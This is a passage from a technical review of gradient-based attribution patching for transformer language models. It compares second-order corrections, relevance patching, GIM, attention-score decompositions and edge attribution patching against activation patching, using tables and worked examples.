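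| Later year | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Later year | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | not run | not run |
| Later year | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Factual | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Factual | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

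One second-order step reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen pairs. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a second-order expansion, as in the −2 to 6 example. Several smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. The best result at larger scale was for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, where five steps removed 82% of the gradient's error.

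The benefit was much smaller on factual completion, where five steps removed only 6% to 23% of the error. The IG results suggest a cause other than stronger nonlinearity. IG on a head's own path should converge to the exact patching effect, yet its error with ten points was still 32% to 64% on the factual tasks. In the only reported comparison, on Pythia-410M and IOI, adding points didn't reduce the error, which was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35.

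In seven of the nine pairs with both methods, IG and five-step HVP also differed by less than 0.8 percentage points. This agreement suggests that both had nearly converged, but to values that differ from the recorded patching effects. The path and the reference patch may have been different interventions, for example because they covered different token positions. If so, much of the reported error on factual completion doesn't come from the gradient approximation, and the 42% to 69% figures overstate how badly attribution patching did there.

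Zhang and Wang also measured the error by type of node, as a median over all pairs of component and prompt.

| Node | Median error, gradient | Median error, one second-order step | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, four models | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% | 72–90% |
| Pre-activation neurons, three models | 33–35% | 12–16% | 56–67% |
| Post-activation neurons, two models | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% | 2–7% |
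| Residual stream, two models | 42–45% | 14% | 66–70% |
| MLP layer output, one model | 46% | 16% | 68% |

The main text of their paper describes the reductions for heads and neurons as reductions in top-5 error, but the appendix shows that they are reductions in median error. On Pythia-410M's factual prompts, one step reduced the median error by 72% but the top-5 error by less than 5%. The correction improved the estimate for a typical head, which was already good, but did little for the five heads with the largest effects, the ones an analyst most wants to find.

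The correction hardly improves the estimates for post-activation neurons, which is useful in practice because these are the recommended nodes for neurons. For sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, one second-order step reduced the mean absolute error by 81% to 86%, but the uncorrected estimates already correlated with the patching effects at above 0.999.

Error also fell with other kinds of contrast. One step reduced the median error by 78% to 90% in most tests that replaced activations with zero or with values from a different prompt, but by only 36% to 50% on Pythia-410M's IOI task. On factual prompts that swapped one landmark for another, the mean absolute error fell by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. This suggests that the correction can work on factual recall, at least on average over heads.

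More accurate estimates did not always improve the ranking. Kendall's τ hardly changed, going from 0.568 to 0.567 on GPT-2's IOI task and from 0.719 to 0.734 on Gemma-2-2B's factual task. The gains were larger near the top of the ranking. On GPT-2's year task, five steps raised the average overlap with the true top five heads from 70% to 83%. Head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 ranks 7th on IOI by true effect, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. One step moved it up to 12th and raised its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, just over half of the true value of 0.765.

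### Local or downstream error

Zhang and Wang directly tested their claim that most of the error arises downstream on pre-activation neurons. They found that the curvature of the whole score was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of a neuron's activation function, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

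The chain rule shows why this test is weak. Let $f$ be the neuron's activation function, $z$ its pre-activation and $M$ the score as a function of the neuron's output. The second derivative of the score is

$$\frac{d^2 M(f(z))}{dz^2}=M'(f(z))\,f''(z)+M''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity and the second from the network downstream. A proper local correction is therefore $\tfrac12 M'f''(z)\,\delta^2$. The formula printed for the test, $\tfrac12 f''(z)\,\delta^2$, omits $M'$, which converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the score.

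Leaving out the factor $M'$ can produce a large error even if the downstream network is linear. If $M'$ is 0.02 and the pre-activation goes from 0 to 1, the true effect is 0.0168 and the gradient estimate is 0.0100. Adding the local term with $M'$ included gives 0.0180, whereas adding the term as printed, without $M'$, gives 0.409, about 24 times the true effect. $M'$ also varies from neuron to neuron, so the two curvatures could be almost uncorrelated even if all the error were local.

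If the downstream network is linear, $M''$ is zero, so by the chain rule the neuron's own function accounts for the entire error. This contradicts another argument by Zhang and Wang, that the local curvature should matter little because most downstream operations are linear.

Their measurements by node type are better evidence, and they suggest that most of the error for neurons comes from the local function, GELU. Moving the node from before GELU to after it removes about 82% of the median error in Pythia-2.8B and 88% in Pythia-410M. One second-order step on the pre-activation removes 56% and 67%, respectively, and takes more compute. Any error that remains at post-activation neurons must come from downstream, but the second-order correction removes only 2% to 7% of it.

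According to the appendix, the patched activation for attention heads is TransformerLens's `hook_z`, the head's output before its final linear map. This node comes after the head's own softmax and has no nonlinear function immediately after it, so all of its error is downstream by definition. The experiments confirm that this error can be substantial for heads with large effects, and that curvature at the clean value captures part of it. They don't measure the error from the head's own softmax, so they can't show how the two compare.

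The main comparison omits AtP*, but an appendix reports results for a version of it on Pythia-410M, where it lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for one second-order step. Zhang and Wang wrote this version from the AtP* paper's description, but as they describe it, it differs from the original in two ways. It makes the softmax linear in the backward pass instead of recomputing the attention weights, and it removes gradients from components whose activation region changes instead of dropping one layer at a time. The original QK fix wouldn't change a head-output estimate, so these figures are weak evidence of how well that fix works.

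Zhang and Wang did not measure queries or keys. The best evidence for those nodes is still that Kramár and colleagues found fewer false negatives after recomputing the attention weights, which shows that the local softmax had caused many of the false negatives. The two findings are compatible because the error that remains at a query after the QK fix is the kind that Zhang and Wang measured at head outputs.

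An analyst could therefore combine the corrections. For a query, the QK fix gives the exact change in the head's output, and an HVP at that output along this change adds a second-order term for everything after it. For a key, the analyst would take the HVP along the changes at all later positions together, so it would include the interactions between positions that the QK fix misses. In the earlier case where either of two positions is enough to preserve the answer, patching the key lowers the score by 3, but the individual estimates sum to zero. If the score depends on the product of the two disruptions, the joint second-order term recovers the full −3. The combination would still fail with a saturated softmax in a later layer, for the same reason that one second-order step fails on the two-key example.

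## Changing the backward pass through attention and normalization

Integrated gradients and second-order corrections need extra backward passes because they collect more information about the true function. Another family of methods keeps attribution patching's single backward pass but changes how it is computed through particular operations. The result is no longer the gradient of the score, but it can estimate the effect of a large patch better than the gradient does. Some of these methods, however, deliberately estimate something other than the effect of patching one node.

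### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for finding which inputs account for a network's output. LRP starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each operation with rules that aim to keep the total constant from layer to layer. An activation's share, called its relevance, equals the activation multiplied by a propagation coefficient $\rho$. Relevance patching (RelP) puts this coefficient where attribution patching has the gradient:

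$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = \rho(a)\cdot(a'-a)$$

RelP requires the same three passes as attribution patching. Most of its rules treat part of an operation as a constant in the backward pass and leave the forward pass unchanged.

| Operation | Rule | Result in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the measured size of the stream constant | The step becomes linear |
| GELU or SiLU | Write the function as its input times a factor, and hold the factor constant | The slope becomes output divided by input |
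| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant | Only the values receive credit |
| Product in a gated MLP | Hold half of the product constant | The gradient halves |
| Linear map | No change | Ordinary gradient |

The GELU rule replaces the tangent to GELU at the clean value with a line from the origin to the same point on the curve. It is exact if the patch sets the pre-activation to zero. When a pre-activation goes from 2 to 0, for example, the rule correctly gives a fall of 1.95 in GELU's output, while the gradient estimate is a fall of 2.17. But the rule greatly underestimates the change when a neuron switches on. For the earlier patch from −3 to 2, it gives +0.007, while the true change is +1.96. Its estimate has the right sign, unlike the gradient estimate of −0.06.

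### What frozen attention weights leave out

With the attention rule, the backward pass treats a head's output as

$$z_t = \sum_{j\le t} [w_{tj}]_{\text{const}}\, v_j$$

Queries and keys affect $z_t$ only through the weights, so their coefficients are zero. Every query and key in the model therefore gets an estimate of zero, however large its patching effect. The rule also ignores effects along every longer path through a later query or key. On IOI, for example, the heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small influence the prediction largely by changing the queries of the name-copying heads, so their estimates would omit that part of their effect.

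Freezing the attention weights in the backward pass therefore approximates a different intervention, patching a node while holding all later attention weights at their clean values. This misses little of the node's effect if most of it passes through the value vectors, as it did in *Whose Effect Is It?*. But it can't explain why a head attends where it does, because it omits the node's effect on attention weights.

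In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) compared two versions of LRP: AttnLRP, which propagates relevance through the softmax, and CP-LRP, which blocks the gradient through the attention weights. On 300 sentences in GPT-2 Small, they zeroed the input embeddings one by one, from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the target token's probability. AttnLRP scored 0.066 and CP-LRP 0.049, against about zero for a random ranking. Freezing the attention weights therefore made the ranking worse but kept much of its advantage over a random one.

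The IOI task shows more clearly where the loss occurs. The second mention of the repeated name should count against predicting that name, because it triggers the heads that suppress the name. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the prompt's positive credit that this token received for predicting its own name. It was 2% with AttnLRP and 26% with CP-LRP. In control prompts without a repeated name, the name in the same slot received 54% with AttnLRP and 74% with CP-LRP. CP-LRP thus captures some of the suppression but misses more of it than AttnLRP does, as expected if it blocks the route through the queries. Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison has no ground truth, so a lower share doesn't by itself prove that a method is better.

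Their own method, UNPACK, holds the attention weights at their clean values but still credits queries and keys. It divides a head's credit equally between the query, key and value, then divides each third among the earlier components that contributed to the query-key product or the value. In GPT-2 Small, the suppressing heads always appeared among the query inputs of the name-copying heads, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the key inputs less than half the time, with a median rank of 10. Earlier patching experiments had also found that the suppressing heads affect the name-copying heads through their queries.

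The equal split is a convention, though, and UNPACK's credit does not estimate a patching effect. Components in layer 0 received high credit whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name. Chen and colleagues suggest that these components act like a bias term, contributing to every prediction without being specific to the task. To separate them from task-specific components, Chen and colleagues had to compare matched prompts. Attribution patching already includes this comparison because it multiplies the gradient by the activation difference between the prompts.

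### RelP's results on indirect objects

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues listed the attention rule but did not use it in their experiments. They backpropagated through the attention softmax as usual, so their results provide no evidence about freezing attention weights. They used the normalization, activation and linear rules in every model, and the gate rule only in Qwen2 and Gemma-2.

They compared the estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, where the contrast prompt swapped the subject and the indirect object. The score was the logit difference. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the patching effects for MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream.

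| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Stream, AtP | Stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
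| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The average gain was 0.44 for MLP outputs, 0.23 for the residual stream and 0.09 for attention outputs. Most of the gain for attention outputs came from GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. In the other six models, attribution patching already had a correlation of 0.88 or above with patching on attention outputs.

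Gradient estimates are therefore not always worst at attention nodes. This doesn't contradict the earlier results on queries and keys, because an attention output comes after its own softmax and so avoids that softmax's saturation. The MLP nodes were also whole layer outputs, which change far more under a patch than a single neuron does.

The correlation of 0.006 for GPT-2 Large also needs careful interpretation, because very wrong estimates for one layer with large values could bring a Pearson correlation close to zero even if the other estimates were good. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that the visible failures in GPT-2 Small were in the residual stream and the first MLP layer, the same two places where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable.

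RelP's correlations for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, were only 0.55 to 0.62. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small or medium-sized, that the rules have to suit the architecture, and that the gains for attention were smaller. They also used RelP and ten-step integrated gradients to select sparse autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The two methods found about equally faithful sets of features, but RelP needed much less compute.

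### Why freezing the normalization can help

They did not test the rules one at a time, but a small example shows how the normalization rule could produce such gains. If a residual stream has two entries and a normalization step scales it to length 1, a patch that replaces the stream $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$ changes the normalized stream by $(-1, +1)$.

The gradient estimate of this change is $(0, +1)$. Rescaling a vector doesn't affect its normalized version, so the gradient discards the part of any change that points along the clean stream. If the score depends only on the first entry, the estimate is zero although the true effect is −1. With the length held constant, the estimate is $(-1, +1)$, which is exact because the clean and contrast streams have the same length.

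For a small component, the gradient can be more accurate than the frozen rule. If a patch changes the stream from $(10, 0)$ to $(9, 0)$, the normalized stream stays at $(1, 0)$. The gradient correctly gives zero, but the frozen rule gives −0.1 for the first entry. Freezing the normalization therefore probably helps when a patch replaces most of the stream with another vector of similar size, and hurts when the patch slightly lengthens or shortens the stream.

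This fits the large gains for the residual stream. It may also explain the gain for the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, whose output resembles a second token embedding and could make up much of the early residual stream. The case for frozen normalization is weaker for individual heads and neurons, which attribution patching handles best.

### Attention self-repair

Normalization means that enlarging one component shrinks the others' share of the normalized stream. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found a similar interaction inside the attention softmax and named it attention self-repair. When two positions hold similar content and one loses its attention score, the softmax shifts the weight to the other and the head's output barely changes.

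The gradient of an attention score shows when this happens. For one query, let $g_k$ be the gradient of the model's score with respect to the attention weight $w_k$. Raising the attention score $s_j$ raises its own weight at the rate $w_j(1-w_j)$ and lowers every other weight $w_k$ at the rate $w_j w_k$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = w_j(1-w_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\neq j} w_j w_k\, g_k$$

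The weights sum to one, so $1-w_j$ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = w_j \sum_{k\neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

(Edin and colleagues use the letter $s$ for the weights, so their version reads $s_j\sum_k s_k(g_j-g_k)$.)

Each term in the sum is small if either factor is small. Saturation makes $w_k$ tiny for every other position. Self-repair can occur with evenly spread attention, because it requires only that all positions with much weight have nearly the same $g$, for example because their value vectors are alike.

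In their example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. If the model's score equals the head's output, the gradients $g$ are also 1, 1 and 0, and the gradient for the first attention score is $0.5\,[0.5\,(1-1) + 0\,(1-0)] = 0$. Ablating a score here means making it so low that its position gets no attention.

| Ablated attention scores | New weights | Head output | Effect |
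|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | – |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 |

The gradient estimate for each of the first two scores is zero, and so is the effect of ablating that score alone, so the gradient makes no linearization error here. More integration steps, a second-order term or an exact rerun would also give zero. Only the joint ablation shows that the model depends on these positions. An analyst who considers zero the wrong answer is therefore asking what happens when several scores change together, which is a different causal question. This is the same redundancy problem as with nodes A and B, but within a single softmax.

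Patching a query, by contrast, can change both scores at once. Suppose the scores are 10, 10 and 0, which give nearly the same weights as in the table. If patching the query lowers the first two scores to −10, almost all the attention moves to the third position and the output falls by 1.00. The gradient estimate is only −0.0005. This is a real false negative for a single node, and the QK fix corrects it completely by recomputing the three weights from the patched query. Handling self-repair therefore requires a new method mainly for joint changes that no single query patch produces, or for components further upstream, where the QK fix doesn't apply.

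### GIM's three changes

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the joint effect. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. At each attention softmax, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the weights and uses these softer weights in the gradient.
2. It holds the size used by each normalization step constant, as RelP does.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations: attention weights by values, queries by keys, and the two parts of a gated MLP.

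The forward pass keeps the original weights, and the compute is close to that of attribution patching.

A higher temperature moves weight towards positions that had almost none. Those positions usually hold different content, so the differences $g_j - g_k$ no longer vanish. With scores of 10, 10 and 0, the softer weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. Using these weights in the gradient formula makes each of the first two gradients about 150 times larger. If both scores fall by 20, the estimated effect grows from −0.0005 to −0.067, which makes the node much more visible but is still fifteen times smaller than the true joint effect of −1.00.

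The same change raises the gradient of any saturated weight, whether or not the patch moves that weight. In the earlier two-key example, when a patch moves the score gap from 6 to −2, softening the weights changes the estimate from −0.02 to −0.36, closer to the true −0.88. But when a patch moves the gap from 6 to 10, softening changes the estimate from +0.01 to +0.18, while the true change is +0.002. Softening can therefore reduce false negatives but add false positives. The QK fix avoids this because it uses the actual patched scores.

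The halving corrects a double count. Edin and colleagues give a case in which an input of 3 feeds a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient-based estimate adds the effect through the query, with the key fixed, to the effect through the key, with the query fixed. Each effect is 180, so the estimate is 360, and halving it gives the correct value of 180.

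This works because the contrast value is zero. If the input falls from 3 to 2 instead, the product falls from 180 to 80, a change of −100. The gradient estimate is −120, and the halved estimate is −60. For a product of this kind, halving improves the estimate only when the contrast value is less than half the clean value.

It also assumes that the patch changes both factors. If a patch changes only a head's value, the gradient is already exact for that step, so halving it makes the estimate half what it should be. The gradient for a query or key is halved twice, once at the query-key product and once where the attention weights multiply the values. These halvings will probably affect the order when GIM is used to rank different types of node together.

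### How well the evidence supports GIM

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in real models by selecting softmax rows that contained one of the most important 1% of attention weights, at least two weights above 0.01, and nearly equal gradients across those weights. They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together usually had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately. The softened gradient followed the joint effect more closely than the ordinary gradient did.

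This is good evidence that self-repair occurs and that softening helps when it does. But cases were selected only if their gradients were nearly equal, which makes separate effects small, so the comparison can't show how well the softened gradient works on attention scores in general. It also measured the effect of ablating scores, while an analyst usually wants the effect of a query, head or neuron.

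Edin and colleagues tested how much each change contributes by removing one at a time from GIM and using it to rank input tokens. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the model's output as the highest-ranked tokens are replaced, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same measure starting with the lowest-ranked tokens, so lower is better. The table averages their figures over five models and six datasets.

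| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without softened attention | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halved gradients | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Of GIM's three changes, softened attention, the one aimed at self-repair, mattered least. Removing it lowered comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 combinations, raised it in nine and left it unchanged in four. Most of GIM's advantage on this task came from the other two, which earlier LRP work had proposed.

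Those two changes improve the results more together than the sum of their separate gains. The plain gradient had an average comprehensiveness of 0.38. Frozen normalization alone raised it to 0.39 and the halving alone raised it to 0.49, while both together raised it to 0.66. Softened attention alone gave 0.37, slightly worse than the plain gradient. An analyst who adopts only one rule from such a method may get little or none of its benefit.

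These tests replaced several tokens at once with the embedding of a space, so they favor methods that estimate joint effects and don't show that GIM's estimates match single-node patching. Edin and colleagues expected the component results to carry over to finding circuits because both tasks use the same gradients, and full GIM did well on a circuit benchmark. In a separate layer-by-layer comparison that also included the softmax correction from AtP*, GIM performed best in the early layers, while a version of integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late layers.

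GIM treats every upstream change as if it affected all interacting attention scores together. The GIM paper calls this naive and says that the right choice between a joint and an individual effect depends on the causal question. It also calls the halving an oversimplification, since one component may affect a query much more than the matching key. The temperature was chosen using Gemma-2-2B on two of the six evaluation datasets, and other temperatures suited other combinations of model and dataset better.

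GIM's softened softmax is hard to justify for approximating single-node patching, because it can assign a large effect to an attention score that has no effect when patched alone. It is suited to finding redundant mechanisms, which single-node patching would miss.

### Splitting an attention score into parts

Anthropic also deliberately freezes attention weights in its attribution graphs, which show how features inside a model influence one another on a given prompt. Freezing the weights makes the influence between features linear, but the graph can then show only what a head copied. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the model reading "Sally" from the earlier "Sally" token, but it couldn't show why the heads attended to that token.

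Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part without a gradient through the softmax. They used the fact that an attention score is linear in the residual stream at the query position and also linear in the stream at the key position. Sparse autoencoders express each stream as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. If $x_t^{(a)}$ and $x_j^{(b)}$ are these parts at the two positions, multiplying out gives

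$$s_{tj} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{a}\sum_{b} \big(x_t^{(a)}\big)^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j^{(b)}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key maps. Each term, which Kamath and colleagues call a QK attribution, is the contribution of one pair of parts, and the terms sum exactly to the score. If a normalization step comes first, the method makes that step linear before splitting the stream.

Kamath and colleagues calculated how much of the influence between two features passed through each head to choose which heads to examine. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a few heads carried most of the influence, and their attention scores depended partly on features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the "Sally" token. The researchers then suppressed those features only in the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they held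 the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same result, which suggests that the other heads compensate when their attention can change.

In another case, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they clashed. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". These interventions show that the feature pairs had a causal effect, which the size of a term in the sum alone could not show.

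The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a term that adds 5 to the score of every position leaves the attention weights unchanged, even if it is the largest part of each score. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores without directly explaining the competition between positions. They could inspect the terms for competing positions by hand but had no automatic way to find the important ones.

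### Explaining the attention weight

In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella's attention-causal communication (ACC) took competing positions into account by explaining how far a score exceeds the average of all the others. It used singular value decomposition to split the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, each pair linking one direction in the query position's stream to one in the key position's. It then looked for a small set of directions and earlier components that together accounted for the difference.

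This difference is linear, so it is easy to divide among components, but it can misrepresent their effect on the attention weight. For example, with ten positions, the head's chosen position might score 5, a rival 4 and the other eight 0. A component that lowers those eight scores to −10 appears very important because it widens the gap between the chosen position's score and the average of the other nine by 8.9. But the attention weight on the chosen position rises only from 0.70 to 0.73, because the eight positions already had little weight.

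ACC++, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaces the linear difference with the attention weight. Every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their contribution to the weight, using integrated gradients through the softmax. It then removes the highest-ranked signal, recomputes the weight and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. Recomputing matters because it gives the exact weight, while the ranking is approximate.

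Repeating the procedure for the heads that produced those signals traces a graph through the model. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the average graph shrank from 205 nodes and 639 connections with ACC to 85 nodes and 154 connections with ACC++. In Gemma-2-2B, it shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 connections to 87 nodes and 215 connections. The smaller graphs still met the attention test, which suggests that many of the components ACC included weren't needed to explain the attention.

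The signals can also distinguish uses of the same head. In GPT-2 Small, a name-copying head in layer 9 received different signals depending on which of the two opening names the sentence later repeated. An automatic labelling procedure described one signal as marking the second item in a pair. This signal helped only when the right answer came second. The procedure found a description that passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. A language model both wrote and judged the descriptions, so they are tentative and still need checking.

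ACC++ needs no contrast prompt, but its removals measure the effect on one attention weight, not on the model's output. These effects can differ under self-repair. For example, a signal may fully explain why a head attends to one of two positions with the same content, but removing it only shifts the attention to the other position and leaves the output unchanged. The method also depends on a heuristic threshold and doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

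## Attributing to connections: path patching, edge scores and circuit faithfulness

A node's score combines the effects of every route from the node to the model's output, so it doesn't show which later components use the node's output. A list of high-scoring heads therefore doesn't explain how those heads work together. To find out, researchers score the edges of the model's computational graph. Each edge carries one component's output into another component's input, and there are many edges because each component receives input from all the earlier ones. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the logits and accounts for some behaviour of the model.

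### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022, in the study that mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Take a head in layer 7 as the sender and the query of a name-copying head in layer 9 as the receiver. To measure how much the sender matters through that query alone, an analyst takes three steps:

1. Run the clean and contrast prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output set to its contrast value and every other head's output held at its clean value. Record the receiver's query.
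3. Run the clean prompt again, changing only the receiver's query to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the score.

Patching the whole sender would also send its new output to the other later heads, the MLP layers and the logits. Suppose that changes the logit difference by −1.2. Path patching might give −0.5 for the query of one name-copying head, −0.4 for the query of another, and zero for the direct edge to the logits. The layer-7 head would then matter mainly because it affects where two later heads attend. The separate effects needn't add up to −1.2. If either name-copying head can partly compensate for the other, changing both queries at once lowers the logit difference by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

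Path patching changes only the part of the receiver's query that comes from one sender, whereas ordinary patching replaces the whole query with the stored contrast query, which reflects changes in every earlier component.

Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute in the second step, so a change that reaches the query through an MLP layer counts as part of the connection. Most later methods treat each MLP layer as a component with its own edges. The second step then needs no run, because the receiver's new input is its clean input plus the change in the sender's output. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to arbitrary sets of paths and used it to test claims that a behaviour depends only on those paths.

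The difficulty is the number of edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,491, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and each needs its own forward pass. A head in layer $\ell$, counting from zero, has $1+13\ell$ possible senders: the token embeddings, plus twelve heads and one MLP from each earlier layer. Each head reads from them separately through its query, key and value. Across all layers, this gives 31,320 edges into attention heads. Another 1,014 go into the MLPs and 157 into the logits.

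The same calculation gives 179,749 edges for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the number Zhang and Wang report, if we count a separate key and value for every head. In that model, groups of heads share keys and values, so the graph treats one shared key as several separate receivers.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these forward passes with a gradient estimate, which they named edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the output of sender $u$ on the clean and contrast prompts, and let $h_v$ be the input of receiver $v$. Changing one edge adds $z'_u - z_u$ to this input and leaves the other inputs to $v$ alone. If $F_v$ is the score as a function of the receiver's input, a first-order expansion gives

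$$F_v(h_v + z'_u - z_u) - F_v(h_v) \;\approx\; (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \nabla_{h_v}\mathcal{L}$$

This is attribution patching with the activation difference taken at the sender and the gradient taken at the receiver. It takes the same three passes, plus one dot product per edge. Syed and colleagues built a circuit by averaging each edge's score over many prompt pairs, ranking the edges by absolute score and keeping the top-ranked ones.

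The gradient at a sender's output is the sum of the gradients at the inputs it feeds, so a node's ordinary estimate is exactly the sum of the EAP scores for its outgoing edges. Scoring the edges separately can expose effects that cancel in the node's total. In the earlier example, a neuron had a direct effect of −1.00 and an overestimated indirect effect of +0.99, so the node's estimate was −0.01. EAP gives −1.00 to the edge to the logits and +0.99 to the edge to the later layer, and both rank high. EAP does not reveal cancellation among the receiver's routes to the output, because each edge score sums over all of them.

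Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact edge patching on a small model that completes Python docstrings. The match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. The low slope mostly reflects scatter, so their conclusion that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are goes too far. A least-squares slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, and the correlation here is 0.52, so the estimates and the measured effects varied by almost the same amount. EAP did overestimate the outlying edges they examined, whose effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its contrast value.

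Despite these errors, EAP did well at recovering circuits that researchers had mapped by hand. ACDC, the main competing method, patches edges exactly and discards those that barely change the score. EAP separated the known circuit's edges from the others better than ACDC on two of three tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. On the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend this combination. They also caution that circuits found by hand are imperfect.

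### Edges into queries and keys

An analyst who scores nodes can avoid a component's own nonlinear step by choosing post-activations and head outputs. This is not possible with edge scores, because EAP takes the gradient at the receiver's input, before the receiver's computation. The gradient for an edge into an MLP layer therefore passes through the nonlinear functions of all that layer's neurons, and the gradient for an edge into a query or key passes through the softmax. In GPT-2 Small, 20,880 edges (64% of the total) end at a query or key.

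All the edges into one query share the same gradient, so if the receiving head's attention starts out saturated, they all get small scores. A circuit built from the highest-scoring edges may then include the head but omit all the edges that determine where it attends.

Patching edges one at a time can also understate their combined effect, even when each effect is measured exactly. In the two-key example, a patch to the query lowered the score gap from 6 to −2, and the attention weight fell by 0.878. Suppose four senders each account for a quarter of the change in the gap. Patching one edge lowers the gap only from 6 to 4, and the weight falls by 0.016. EAP estimates a fall of 0.005, about a third of the true value. But even the four exact effects add up to only 0.062, a fourteenth of the senders' combined effect. An exact method would therefore rank all four edges low, although the head's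 attention depends on them.

The QK fix would work for edges in principle. The analyst would pass the change in the sender's output through the query map, add the result to the clean query and recompute the attention weights. This needs a separate softmax for each pair of sender and query, but no new run of the model. It would correct the first error, raising the estimate from 0.005 to 0.016, but not the second, which comes from changing one edge at a time.

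### Scores with no slope at the clean run

Some analysts measure a patch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's clean output distribution and its patched one. The KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it suits any task and doesn't require the analyst to pick a wrong answer for comparison. With EAP, however, it fails completely. For the divergence

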